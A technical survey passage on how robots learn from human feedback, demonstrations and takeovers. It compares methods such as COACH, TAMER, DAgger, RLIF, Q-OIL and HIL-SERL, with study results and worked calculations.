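3. To allow for the person's reaction time, the trace lags behind the robot by a fixed number of steps.
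4. When feedback arrives, the robot multiplies it by the trace and changes the policy by that amount. Without feedback, the policy stays as it is.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, the trace lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds, so the feedback applied to what the robot had just done. For +4, the trace took almost four minutes to lose half its weight, so a single press could reinforce a whole sequence of movements.

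The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach and turn away from the ball, then to do the same with a cylinder. The robot then alternated between the two. For the fifth, the trainer lured the robot to the cylinder with the ball and then pressed +4. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these tests do not show how well COACH works with a novice.

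TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone, treats feedback as a label. It assumes that the person has a fixed opinion of each action in each state, trains a model to predict that opinion, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It ignores future rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

That choice avoids the endless reward loops that Knox and Stone attributed to high discount factors and people's tendency to praise. They later developed a version that plans ahead using the predicted rewards, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that it needs a model of the environment and special treatment of the states that end the task.

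In the TurtleBot tests, TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It could not reinforce a long sequence, and it tended to forget earlier training. In one test, the trainer used many quick button presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

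This happens because TAMER predicts the size of the reward. Suppose the quick presses added up to 5 for staying, and driving forward had earned 3.5. If the model gives the new press the same weight as the old total, its prediction for staying falls to (5 + 1)/2 = 3, which is lower than the 3.5 for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

### Judging and advising

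Both methods ask people to judge what the robot has done. People may find it easier to tell the robot what to do next. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared judging past actions with recommending the next one in a study of 20 students who had no experience of machine learning. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers told all the students beforehand that the best strategy is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel.

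Ten students judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and ten recommended accelerating left or right. They had half a second per step and could stop whenever they liked. Another paper by Bignold and colleagues gives the exact figures for accuracy and how often people responded.

| | Judging | Advising |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps on which the person responded | 26.9% | 47.3% |

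Advisers also helped on more than twice as many steps in total. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is strong, but the evidence for the difference in response rate is weaker (p = 0.11). The researchers counted it as significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05.

The judges did no better than chance, even though everyone knew the solution. The researchers suspect that delay was the reason. Advice to accelerate left is usually still right a step later, because the best direction rarely changes. But a late judgement is applied to the car's next action, which may be quite different if the car is untrained.

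A rough calculation supports this. If every judgement arrives one step late and the car picks among its three actions at random, praise is correct a third of the time and criticism two thirds of the time. The judges' feedback was 66% positive, so about 0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3 = 45% of it would be correct, close to the 48.5% observed. Delay and a preference for praise could therefore explain nearly all the judges' errors, even though they knew exactly what the car should do.

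Errors caused by delayed feedback are easier to correct than errors caused by a person's lack of knowledge. COACH and TAMER both assign feedback to earlier actions, and a system could also wait for an answer before it moves. Without such a correction, judgements at this level of accuracy are useless even to a method like Advise, which weighs feedback by its consistency. The advisers' figures, by contrast, match those of the better simulated advisor used by Nguyen and colleagues, which helped learners balance a pole.

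### Advice on a task the person misunderstands

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) gave people more time and several ways to help. A real robot arm had to learn the right order for skills it already had, such as grasping and pouring. It announced each action on a touch screen before carrying it out. Twenty people, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot, tried two modes. In both, they could veto the announced action. In the advising mode they could also name a different one, and in the judging mode they could rate the action afterwards.

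In the first task, the robot had to add lemon juice and sugar to a bowl. The researchers tested the policy in simulation after every attempt.

| | Median attempts to reach 80% of the maximum reward | Median time for 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No person (simulated) | 111 | – |
| Advising mode | 5 | 1,041 seconds |
| Judging mode | 5.5 | 1,668 seconds |

The median numbers of attempts exclude one person in the advising mode and two in the judging mode whose robots never reached 80%. Learning speed did not differ significantly between the two modes. Judging worked much better here than in Mountain Car, probably because the robot waited and because people found a way around the restriction. Many people vetoed one action after another until the robot offered the one they wanted, and then praised it. This was in effect a slow way of giving advice, and some people became bored.

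People also misunderstood how to rate the robot's actions. Some rated how well the robot had grasped an object instead of whether grasping was the right step. One person kept giving negative ratings to correct actions because the robot had first suggested a wrong one, and that robot learned poorly.

The robot also stored people's advice and followed it in later attempts, so part of its success may have come from remembering instructions. One participant noticed this and said the robot was replicating, not learning.

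The second task was designed so that some of people's advice would be wrong. The robot had to sort objects into two boxes by weight, which it could sense but people could not see. The objects came in two colours, which were unrelated to the sorting rule. People could give useful advice about picking up an object and carrying it to a box, but they could only guess which box was correct.

To cope with bad guesses, the robot followed its own values instead of stored advice with a probability called self-confidence. This probability stayed at 0 for the first seven attempts and then rose by 0.2 per attempt until it reached 1. The robots reached the maximum reward after a median of 12 attempts with advising and 11 with judging, compared with 16.5 without help. All of them reached it within 20 attempts, typically at about the time they stopped relying on stored advice. The researchers had tuned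 the self-confidence schedule to how quickly the robot learns the task, which a designer would not know for a new task.

As its self-confidence rose, the robot also began to question new advice and propose alternatives. Eight of the 20 people accepted every proposal. Six refused more than 60% of them, including one who refused them all. Some said the robot should have explained its reasons. A person who keeps insisting on the wrong box can make a fully trained robot fail, so the robot in this study may do better after the person stops advising it.

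### When people take over

The experiments so far mostly used buttons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who physically push a robot arm onto the right path. Sixty participants each supervised 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. It would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its attempts without corrections.

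| Robot's success rate if left alone | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 9.8% |

People held the better robot to a higher standard and usually stepped in about a second earlier, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and leave it alone. As with the virtual dog, people responded differently to the same behaviour depending on what the learner had done before.

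This is a problem for algorithms that treat the absence of a correction as approval. The weaker robot would fail 48 of its 64 attempts. People missed about five of those failures and left about 16 successful attempts alone, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. For the better robot, the same calculation gives 1%. The absence of a correction is therefore least reliable as a sign of success early in training, when the robot is still bad at the task. The paper reports 4% for the weaker robot and 7% for the better one, which does not fit its other figures.

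Experience also affects when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them intervene once per recording. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself and intervened closer to the point where it actually got stuck. If an algorithm penalises whatever the robot did just before a takeover, a novice's early takeover may lead it to penalise moves that would have worked.

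The person's action is also not always better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), simulated robots performed three tasks while eight people familiar with remote control supervised them. The supervisors tended to take over when progress stalled, and their action had a higher optimal value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The advisers in Mountain Car did far better, but they chose between two directions and knew the rule. A person steering an arm has to get direction and speed right at every moment, and a slightly clumsy movement counts as worse even if it rescues the attempt.

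Some researchers try to learn from the timing of interventions. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when a person would correct a robot heading for the wrong place. The moment of the correction and its initial direction together helped the robot infer quickly where the person wanted the arm to go. Once the person had finished the correction, timing added little information about the exact target. *MILE* (2025) uses a model of when and how people intervene to train the policy, which ten participants tested on a real robot. Such models also have to allow for inattention, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) represents a distracted expert as one who responds only to critical errors or not at all.

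### Fatigue and inexperience

Whether people get tired depends on the task. In the study with coloured shapes, people missed fewer failures in the second half of the 64 attempts than in the first, so practice outweighed any fatigue. But in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants repeatedly compared recordings of two robot behaviours and chose one, which caused severe fatigue. They made about 41 comparisons within the 30-minute limit, barely enough to fit the researchers' model of a person's preferences.

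In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system should ask for feedback or wait for it. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot moved around them, and rated whether it kept enough distance. One group could give a rating at any time, and the other had to answer a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered.

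| | Average number of ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses when | 5.2 | 78% |
| System asks | 9.2 | 93% |

Prompts produced more ratings without measurably increasing the workload, but the ratings were less informative. Unprompted ratings much more closely matched how safe people said they had felt. The prompts came just after a successful delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. Waiting for feedback can also fail, since the researchers had to exclude four other participants who never gave any.

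The preference for praise has therefore lasted, with 70% of feedback positive in 2006 and 78% or more in 2026. The evidence on fatigue is weaker because these sessions lasted at most about an hour, and training a physical robot can require someone to stay alert for much longer.

Novices typically move more slowly than experts, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people, most of them new to at least one of the teaching methods, recorded 168 demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand, with a joystick or with gestures. About 4% of the demonstrations could have damaged the robot or the equipment if the robot had repeated them.

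Better equipment can make up for some of this. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compares ways of displaying a robot hand to novices who control it remotely. The novices succeeded in 441 of 600 trials with a display that emphasised the thumb and index finger, and in 320 of 600 with one that showed the hand's real shape.

But the larger set of successful demonstrations did not always produce a better robot. When the policy received a full three-dimensional scan of the scene, robots trained on these demonstrations succeeded 46.3% of the time, the worst result of the three displays tested. When the policy instead received the simplified points that the novices had seen, the robots succeeded 57.3% of the time, the best result of the three.

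## Experiments with simulated interveners of known skill

Studies of human teachers rarely show whether a poor result comes from clumsy corrections or bad timing, because the same person supplies both. Researchers can separate the two by simulating the person with one program that makes the corrections and a separate rule that determines when to take over. They can then combine poor corrections with excellent timing, or the reverse, and repeat the training as often as necessary. The results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real person, and recent work suggests that earlier simulations did not resemble one very well.

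### Imitating the corrections

The simplest way to learn from an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It works badly once the learner makes a mistake, because the mistake may lead to states that the expert never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs in a share ε of the expert's states may make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. With an error rate of 1%, that is up to 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

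Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert names the right action for each state it reaches.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains again, and goes back to step 2.

The learner therefore finds out what to do after its own mistakes. If J is the total cost of a run, DAgger's guarantee is

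J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve on the states collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1, the middle term in the 100-step example is 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

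In a kart-racing game, a person's laps were so similar that recording more of them did not improve a policy trained to imitate them. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 one-lap rounds of training. But DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so a learner that imitates a poor expert may do just as poorly.

DAgger is also awkward for people, who have to say which actions the robot should take without being fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes people choose worse actions, because drivers steer by watching how the car responds. In their version, a person takes over when the robot enters an unsafe state and keeps full control until it is safe again. The learner imitates only these recoveries.

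Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving for firm conclusions.

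Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for risky situations. HG-DAgger trains several networks, and the threshold was based on how much they disagreed at the later takeovers. In simulation, the trained car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. In other systems, the robot triggers the handover. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, ThriftyDAgger hands over control when a state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a limit on how much help it may use.

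### Learning from the decision to step in

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has recognised the danger, but a car that imitates the driver will learn to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid the situation altogether, which would be better.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy learner trains on all the data, including the person's corrections, with no reward for the task itself. The value of an action is therefore minus the discounted number of interventions that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a single penalty five steps later is worth −0.99⁵ = −0.95, so training also discourages the actions that lead up to a takeover.

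This only works if the interventions depend on what the robot does. If they start on 10% of steps regardless of its actions, every action has the same value, −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, and the robot can't use the values to choose between actions.

The simulated person in the RLIF experiments has two parts. An *expert* policy supplies the corrections, and a *reference* policy supplies the values for judging the robot. The chance of an intervention in state s is

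- β if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ
- 1 − β otherwise

The tolerance δ is how much worse the robot's action may be before the person objects. With β = 0.95, the person misses 5% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones. (In practice, the researchers used a relative tolerance of about 3%.)

### What the RLIF bound says

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

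V* − V_learned ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε / (1 − γ)

All values are for the real task. V* is the value of the best policy, V_ref that of the reference policy and V_exp that of the expert policy. The learned policy disagrees with the reference policy on some share of its steps and with the expert policy on some share, and ε is the larger of the two. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up, over the whole run, the small losses that the person tolerates.

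The proof assumes that the learner finds a policy with the fewest possible interventions, that β is above 0.5, and that neither the expert nor the reference policy would trigger interventions other than false alarms. For DAgger, the person has no separate reference policy, so the bound contains only V* − V_exp.

Suppose V* = 10, V_ref = 9, V_exp = 4, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.5.

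- For RLIF, the gap is at most min{1, 6} + 0.5 = 1.5, so the learned policy is worth at least 8.5.
- For DAgger, the gap is at most 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so the learned policy is worth at least 3.5.

A person who judges well but steers badly could still train a good robot. However, these numbers only illustrate the formula. One step in the published proof puts the learned policy's value within 0.5 of both V_ref and V_exp, which would rule out a difference of 5 between them. The bound only requires the learned policy's value to be at most 0.5 below either.

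Comparing the two bounds also doesn't prove that RLIF will beat DAgger on a particular task, since each bound covers only the worst case. ε also depends on the policy the learner finds. Under the rule in the experiments, if a robot copied a terrible expert exactly, the only interventions would be false alarms, because its actions would never be worse than the expert's. The reward alone does not rule out that policy, which is consistent with the proof by Pronovost and colleagues that avoiding interventions can still allow poor behaviour.

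### A poor expert with good timing

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation on a hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They trained experts of different skill levels and let them intervene either by the value-based rule or at random. A score of 100 represents a very good policy, and a "10% expert" scores about 10.

| Task and expert | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Cloning the starting data |
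|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% expert | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen, 10% expert | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker, 110% expert | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker, 20% expert | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper, 110% expert | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper, 15% expert | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF ended far above the weakest experts when interventions were timed by value. On the walker, the 20% expert produced a score of 103 with this timing but only 19 with random timing. A poor advisor can therefore still teach a robot which situations to avoid, but much of this benefit disappears when the advisor steps in at random.

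Each learner began with 10 to 50 recorded runs from a data set of expert behaviour. Behavioural cloning on these runs alone scored between 44 and 65, as the last column shows. Poor corrections made HG-DAgger worse than cloning alone on all three tasks. On the pen task, RLIF with the 10% expert scored only 10 points more than cloning, and both results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 18 and 14), so the interventions may have added little. On the walker and the hopper, RLIF's gain over cloning is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

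RLIF offers less benefit when the expert is very good. On the walker, one version of HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF. In that version, the 110% expert took over at random moments and controlled the robot about 85% of the time.

The value-based results in the table also depend on an excellent judge. Scores on the walker fell when the researchers replaced the reference values with those of weaker policies.

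| Expert who steers | 10% judge | 60% judge | 110% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |
| 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |

RLIF tolerates poor control of the robot much better than poor judgement about when to intervene. With an intervener who had excellent judgement but controlled the robot badly, the trained robot scored 79, although the standard deviation was 50. That was higher than the score with an intervener who controlled the robot excellently but had bad judgement. When both control and judgement were poor, the robot scored 34, which is below the 44 from cloning the starting data.

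In two tests on a physical robot arm, a person intervened using a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds. These tests show that the timing of human interventions can be informative enough for RLIF to work, but they did not vary the person's skill or judgement.

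### How people choose the moment

The value-based rule describes someone who evaluates each action instantly. A real person may be distracted, or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* isolates the effect of such delays by keeping the expert's skill the same. Its simulated expert adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over once the total passes a threshold, so a higher threshold means a later takeover. Late corrections show the robot how to recover from serious trouble but not how to avoid it. On a simulated humanoid, with equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

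Delays can do even more harm to a method that uses the timing of takeovers to judge behaviour. The same paper tested EIL, which treats behaviour just before a takeover as bad and undisturbed behaviour as good. On a simulated highway with a human supervisor, the EIL car crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85% of tests for HG-DAgger and 34% for a new method that asks the person to grade how late each takeover was. At a simulated roundabout, however, EIL had slightly fewer crashes than HG-DAgger.

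*MILE* allows for the effort of intervening and for the fact that people have to act before they see the robot's next move. The chance that a person intervenes is

Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. If the person's action is better by 2 and c is 1, the chance is Φ(1) = 84%. If it is better by only 0.5, the chance is Φ(−0.5) = 31%. The "expected value" reflects what the person thinks the robot will do, which may be wrong.

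MILE trains the robot's policy and this model together, so it also learns from steps without an intervention. On four simulated tasks it did at least as well as RLIF, HG-DAgger and Sirius, which imitates both the robot's and the person's actions but weights them differently. But the simulated person followed MILE's own model, which gave MILE an advantage. In the test with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did. The paper acknowledges that the model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

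Supervisors commonly wait before intervening. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress, and the eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* also tended to step in when progress stalled. *Q-OIL* analyses about 200,000 steps from these supervisors' sessions, using a fully trained policy to estimate the values. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, so a single bad action does not explain the timing of takeovers.

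The paper therefore simulates a person who watches progress. This person is more likely to take over when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

The best fit to the human data was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. If each of nine actions lowers the value by 0.02, no single action looks bad, but the total drop is 0.18 and the simulated person is likely to step in. A rule that judges actions one at a time might never react. Because the threshold is negative, the simulated person responds to a clear setback, not just to a pause.

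On human data that had not been used for fitting, the progress rule caught 61% of the steps with an intervention, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. It was still a weak predictor, since only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened. (Random guessing at the human rate achieved about 8% on both measures.)

A simulated person can be useful if it leads researchers to the right conclusions about algorithms, even if it doesn't predict each takeover. *Q-OIL* ranked six algorithms by their final success with real people and then with each simulated person. Only the progress rule produced the same order as real people, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random. Judging single actions favoured HG-DAgger, while random timing favoured the method of HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrections as ordinary experience. The human ranking came from only four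 people and two tasks, but these differences show why conclusions from older simulations, including the RLIF benchmark, may not carry over to real supervisors.

### Corrections as hints for exploration

The corrections in the same data were imperfect. By the paper's estimate, the average action during a takeover corresponded to taking 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action would, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

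The Q-OIL algorithm treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. It adds a small bonus, typically 0.025, to the task reward for each step that the person controls. This encourages the robot to do what the person did during the takeover, unlike RLIF, which discourages what the robot did before it.

An ordinary critic would spread this bonus to earlier actions, including the mistake that made the person step in. During a 20-step takeover, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.025 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01 = 0.46. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, the robot would have a strong incentive to make mistakes that cause the person to take over.

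Q-OIL avoids this with two critics:

- The task critic learns from the task reward alone, with the target r + γ Q_task(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic uses the target r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′), and the actor favours actions that this critic rates highly.

Both targets use the task critic's estimate for the next state, so the bonus applies only to the person's own actions and does not raise the estimated value of the mistake before the takeover. In simulation, Q-OIL performed steadily with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic failed when the bonus was large.

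The paper argues informally that the bonus does not affect the end point, because interventions become rarer and make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer. But if only the person has ever taken a certain action in a certain state, every stored example of it includes the bonus, however large the buffer becomes. A bonus of 0.025 should matter only when two actions are nearly equal in value. The actor also has a small incentive to imitate the person's actions, with a weight that stays fixed throughout training, so some pull towards the person's habits may remain.

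In experiments with a simulated person who watched the robot's progress, Q-OIL learned three object-handling tasks faster than RLIF, HG-DAgger, Sirius, HIL-SERL's method, PVP (which changes the critic to prefer human actions) and a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers also varied this person's skill. When the person always succeeded at the task, most methods did well, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the person was least skilled and succeeded in about half of their attempts.

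Four people then supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something but copied the flaws in the corrections, while RLIF and HIL-SERL's method failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. This test did not include Sirius or PVP, so the evidence that Q-OIL beats them comes from simulated interveners.

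RLIF's failure is consistent with what the paper found about human timing. If the action just before a takeover is usually no worse than any other, the penalty of −1 is applied to the wrong step, and the learner needs much more experience to find which earlier action caused the problem. RLIF was also designed for tasks without a reward, whereas Q-OIL needs one, so the result does not show which method to use when nobody can specify a reward.

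On a physical arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate on three tasks was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy on two tasks for a two-armed robot. It put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the combination in 30%, although each figure comes from only ten attempts.

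## Training physical robots with demonstrations and takeovers

A simulated intervener can supervise hundreds of training runs, but on a physical robot each run takes an hour or more of a person's attention. Researchers therefore usually train one policy per task and stop when the robot succeeds or the time runs out. These experiments show how much a few hours of help can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about what the robot would eventually have learned without that help.

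### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on 12 skills, using one or two robot arms. The skills included fitting a memory card into a motherboard, mounting a part on a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Training usually goes like this:

1. A person steers the robot through the task for about five minutes and marks the moments when it is complete. This gives roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which train an image classifier. During practice, the robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
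2. The person records the 20 to 30 demonstrations that start off the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, choosing ten movements a second. The person watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.
4. The learner updates the critic and the actor from the two replay buffers and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.
5. At first the person takes over often and for long stretches. As the robot improves, the takeovers become shorter and rarer, until it needs none.

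Corrections are sampled more often than the robot's own steps because they go into both buffers, and each buffer supplies half of every batch. Training on the memory-card task produced 32,000 steps. If the demonstration buffer held 4,000 steps by the end, each draw would be nine times as likely to pick a given correction (0.5/32,000 + 0.5/4,000) as a given step of the robot's own (0.5/32,000).

The classifier matters just as much, because it defines the goal. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, warn that a classifier with 95% precision before training can still make many mistakes once the robot starts exploring. If it mistakes 1% of images of unfinished work for success, and the errors are independent, 63% of 100-step attempts will contain at least one false reward. In their system, the operator therefore uses a foot pedal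 to correct the classifier's output during practice, and the system retrains the classifier on those corrections.

### Success after a few hours

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials of every skill. It also assembled a complete shelf in all ten trials by chaining three of the skills. Most skills took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn, including time for computation and resetting the task. The timing belt, which two arms have to thread over pulleys while adjusting a tensioner, took six hours.

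Luo and colleagues compared these robots with imitation learners. For ten of the skills, the imitation learner was HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and about as many corrections. Some of the results were:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
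| Memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Object flipping | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average of all skills | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

The average for imitation includes two skills where live corrections were impractical, flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The imitation learner instead copied 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for whipping. Without these two skills, its average is 54%, so they hardly affect the comparison.

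A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row probably fails less than 3% of the time under the same conditions. That doesn't show how often training would work if someone repeated it with another supervisor. Luo and colleagues also tested the robots in a narrow range of conditions. The starting position varied by at most a few centimetres in most tasks, and none of the tests took place in unstructured surroundings.

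### Training without corrections

To find out how much the human help mattered, Luo and colleagues trained robots on three tasks without some or all of it.

| Human help | Memory card | Dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first two tasks, about ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, while corrections start from the robot's own mistakes. For the flipping task, Luo and colleagues considered live corrections undesirable, and practice after demonstrations was enough. Imitation alone was not enough, succeeding 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

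It is unclear from the scores whether the robots trained without corrections were learning more slowly or would have leveled off at a lower score. The 48% on the memory-card task could be a plateau, or it could have risen to 100% with more training.

Even a score of 0% is ambiguous, because the robot may be stuck or may just need more practice. Dashboard training with HIL-SERL took 36,000 steps, enough for 180 attempts of the maximum length. Suppose a robot without corrections practises for as long and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt. The chance that it never succeeds in 180 attempts is 0.999¹⁸⁰, or 84%. On average, it would reach its first success after about 5.6 hours of movement, and could start improving from there. But after two hours it would probably score 0%, and so would a robot that had settled into pressing the part against the wrong edge, with too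 little randomness left in its actions to ever try anything else.

Only longer training without corrections could separate the two explanations. Within a few hours, though, corrections were essential on two of the three tasks.

Luo and colleagues also tried methods that tie the robot more closely to the demonstrations, again using 200 of them. DAPG, which keeps pulling the policy towards the demonstrated actions, succeeded in 8% of trials on the memory card task and 18% on the dashboard task. Plain imitation did better, at 12% and 35%. A method that trains a small correction on top of a fixed imitation policy never succeeded at either task, but reached 97% on flipping. As the fork example showed, keeping the policy close to flawed demonstrations should lower its final performance. These results fit that prediction, but they also come from limited training.

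### Faster than the teacher

The time per attempt supports a firmer conclusion, because discounting favors faster attempts. In the memory-card task, the discount factor was 0.97 and the robot took ten steps a second. At the start of an attempt, a reward of 1 is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23 if it comes after 4.8 seconds and 0.97⁸³ = 0.08 if it comes after 8.3 seconds. A critic with accurate estimates therefore rates the faster insertion nearly three times as highly, however slowly the person demonstrated it. Imitation learning has no discounted reward that would encourage speed.

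Luo and colleagues describe the speed on most tasks as superhuman, although the published times compare HIL-SERL with imitation learners and not with people. Zhao and colleagues did compare their robots with people. In two of their tasks, inserting a USB plug and closing a bin, the trained robots needed fewer steps than the average successful demonstration. (The people were steering a robot arm, which is slower than using their own hands.)

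So a robot that learns from takeovers can outperform its advisor, at least in speed. But it may still be using the person's general approach, and may have missed a better one that it would have found alone.

### Following people only where they are consistent

HIL-SERL treats a correction like any other experience and uses the critic to estimate its value. Early in training, the critic's estimates are poor, so the robot may learn little from a good correction. An imitation learner uses the correction at once but also copies its flaws. SiLRI, built by Zhao and colleagues, shifts between the two approaches depending on the state.

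The idea came from 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. People made nearly the same movements each time when they picked up the knot, but their movements varied when they needed precision. SiLRI treats this variation as a sign that the person is unsure. It works as follows:

1. One network learns the average human action in each state, β(s), and how much human actions vary there, σ(s).
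2. The robot's action, π(s), should stay close to the average human action, within the limit ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1.
3. Another network sets a weight, λ(s), which rises in states where the robot exceeds the limit and falls towards 0 where it does not.
4. The actor adjusts its actions to minimise [−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1).

Each action has six components between −1 and 1. The limit on the squared distance is 0.22 if the person's actions vary by 0.02, and 1.3 if they vary by 0.2. The higher limit leaves the robot much more room to follow its own critic. Imitation gets 75% of the weight in the last formula when λ is 3, and 23% when λ is 0.3. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at around 0.3.

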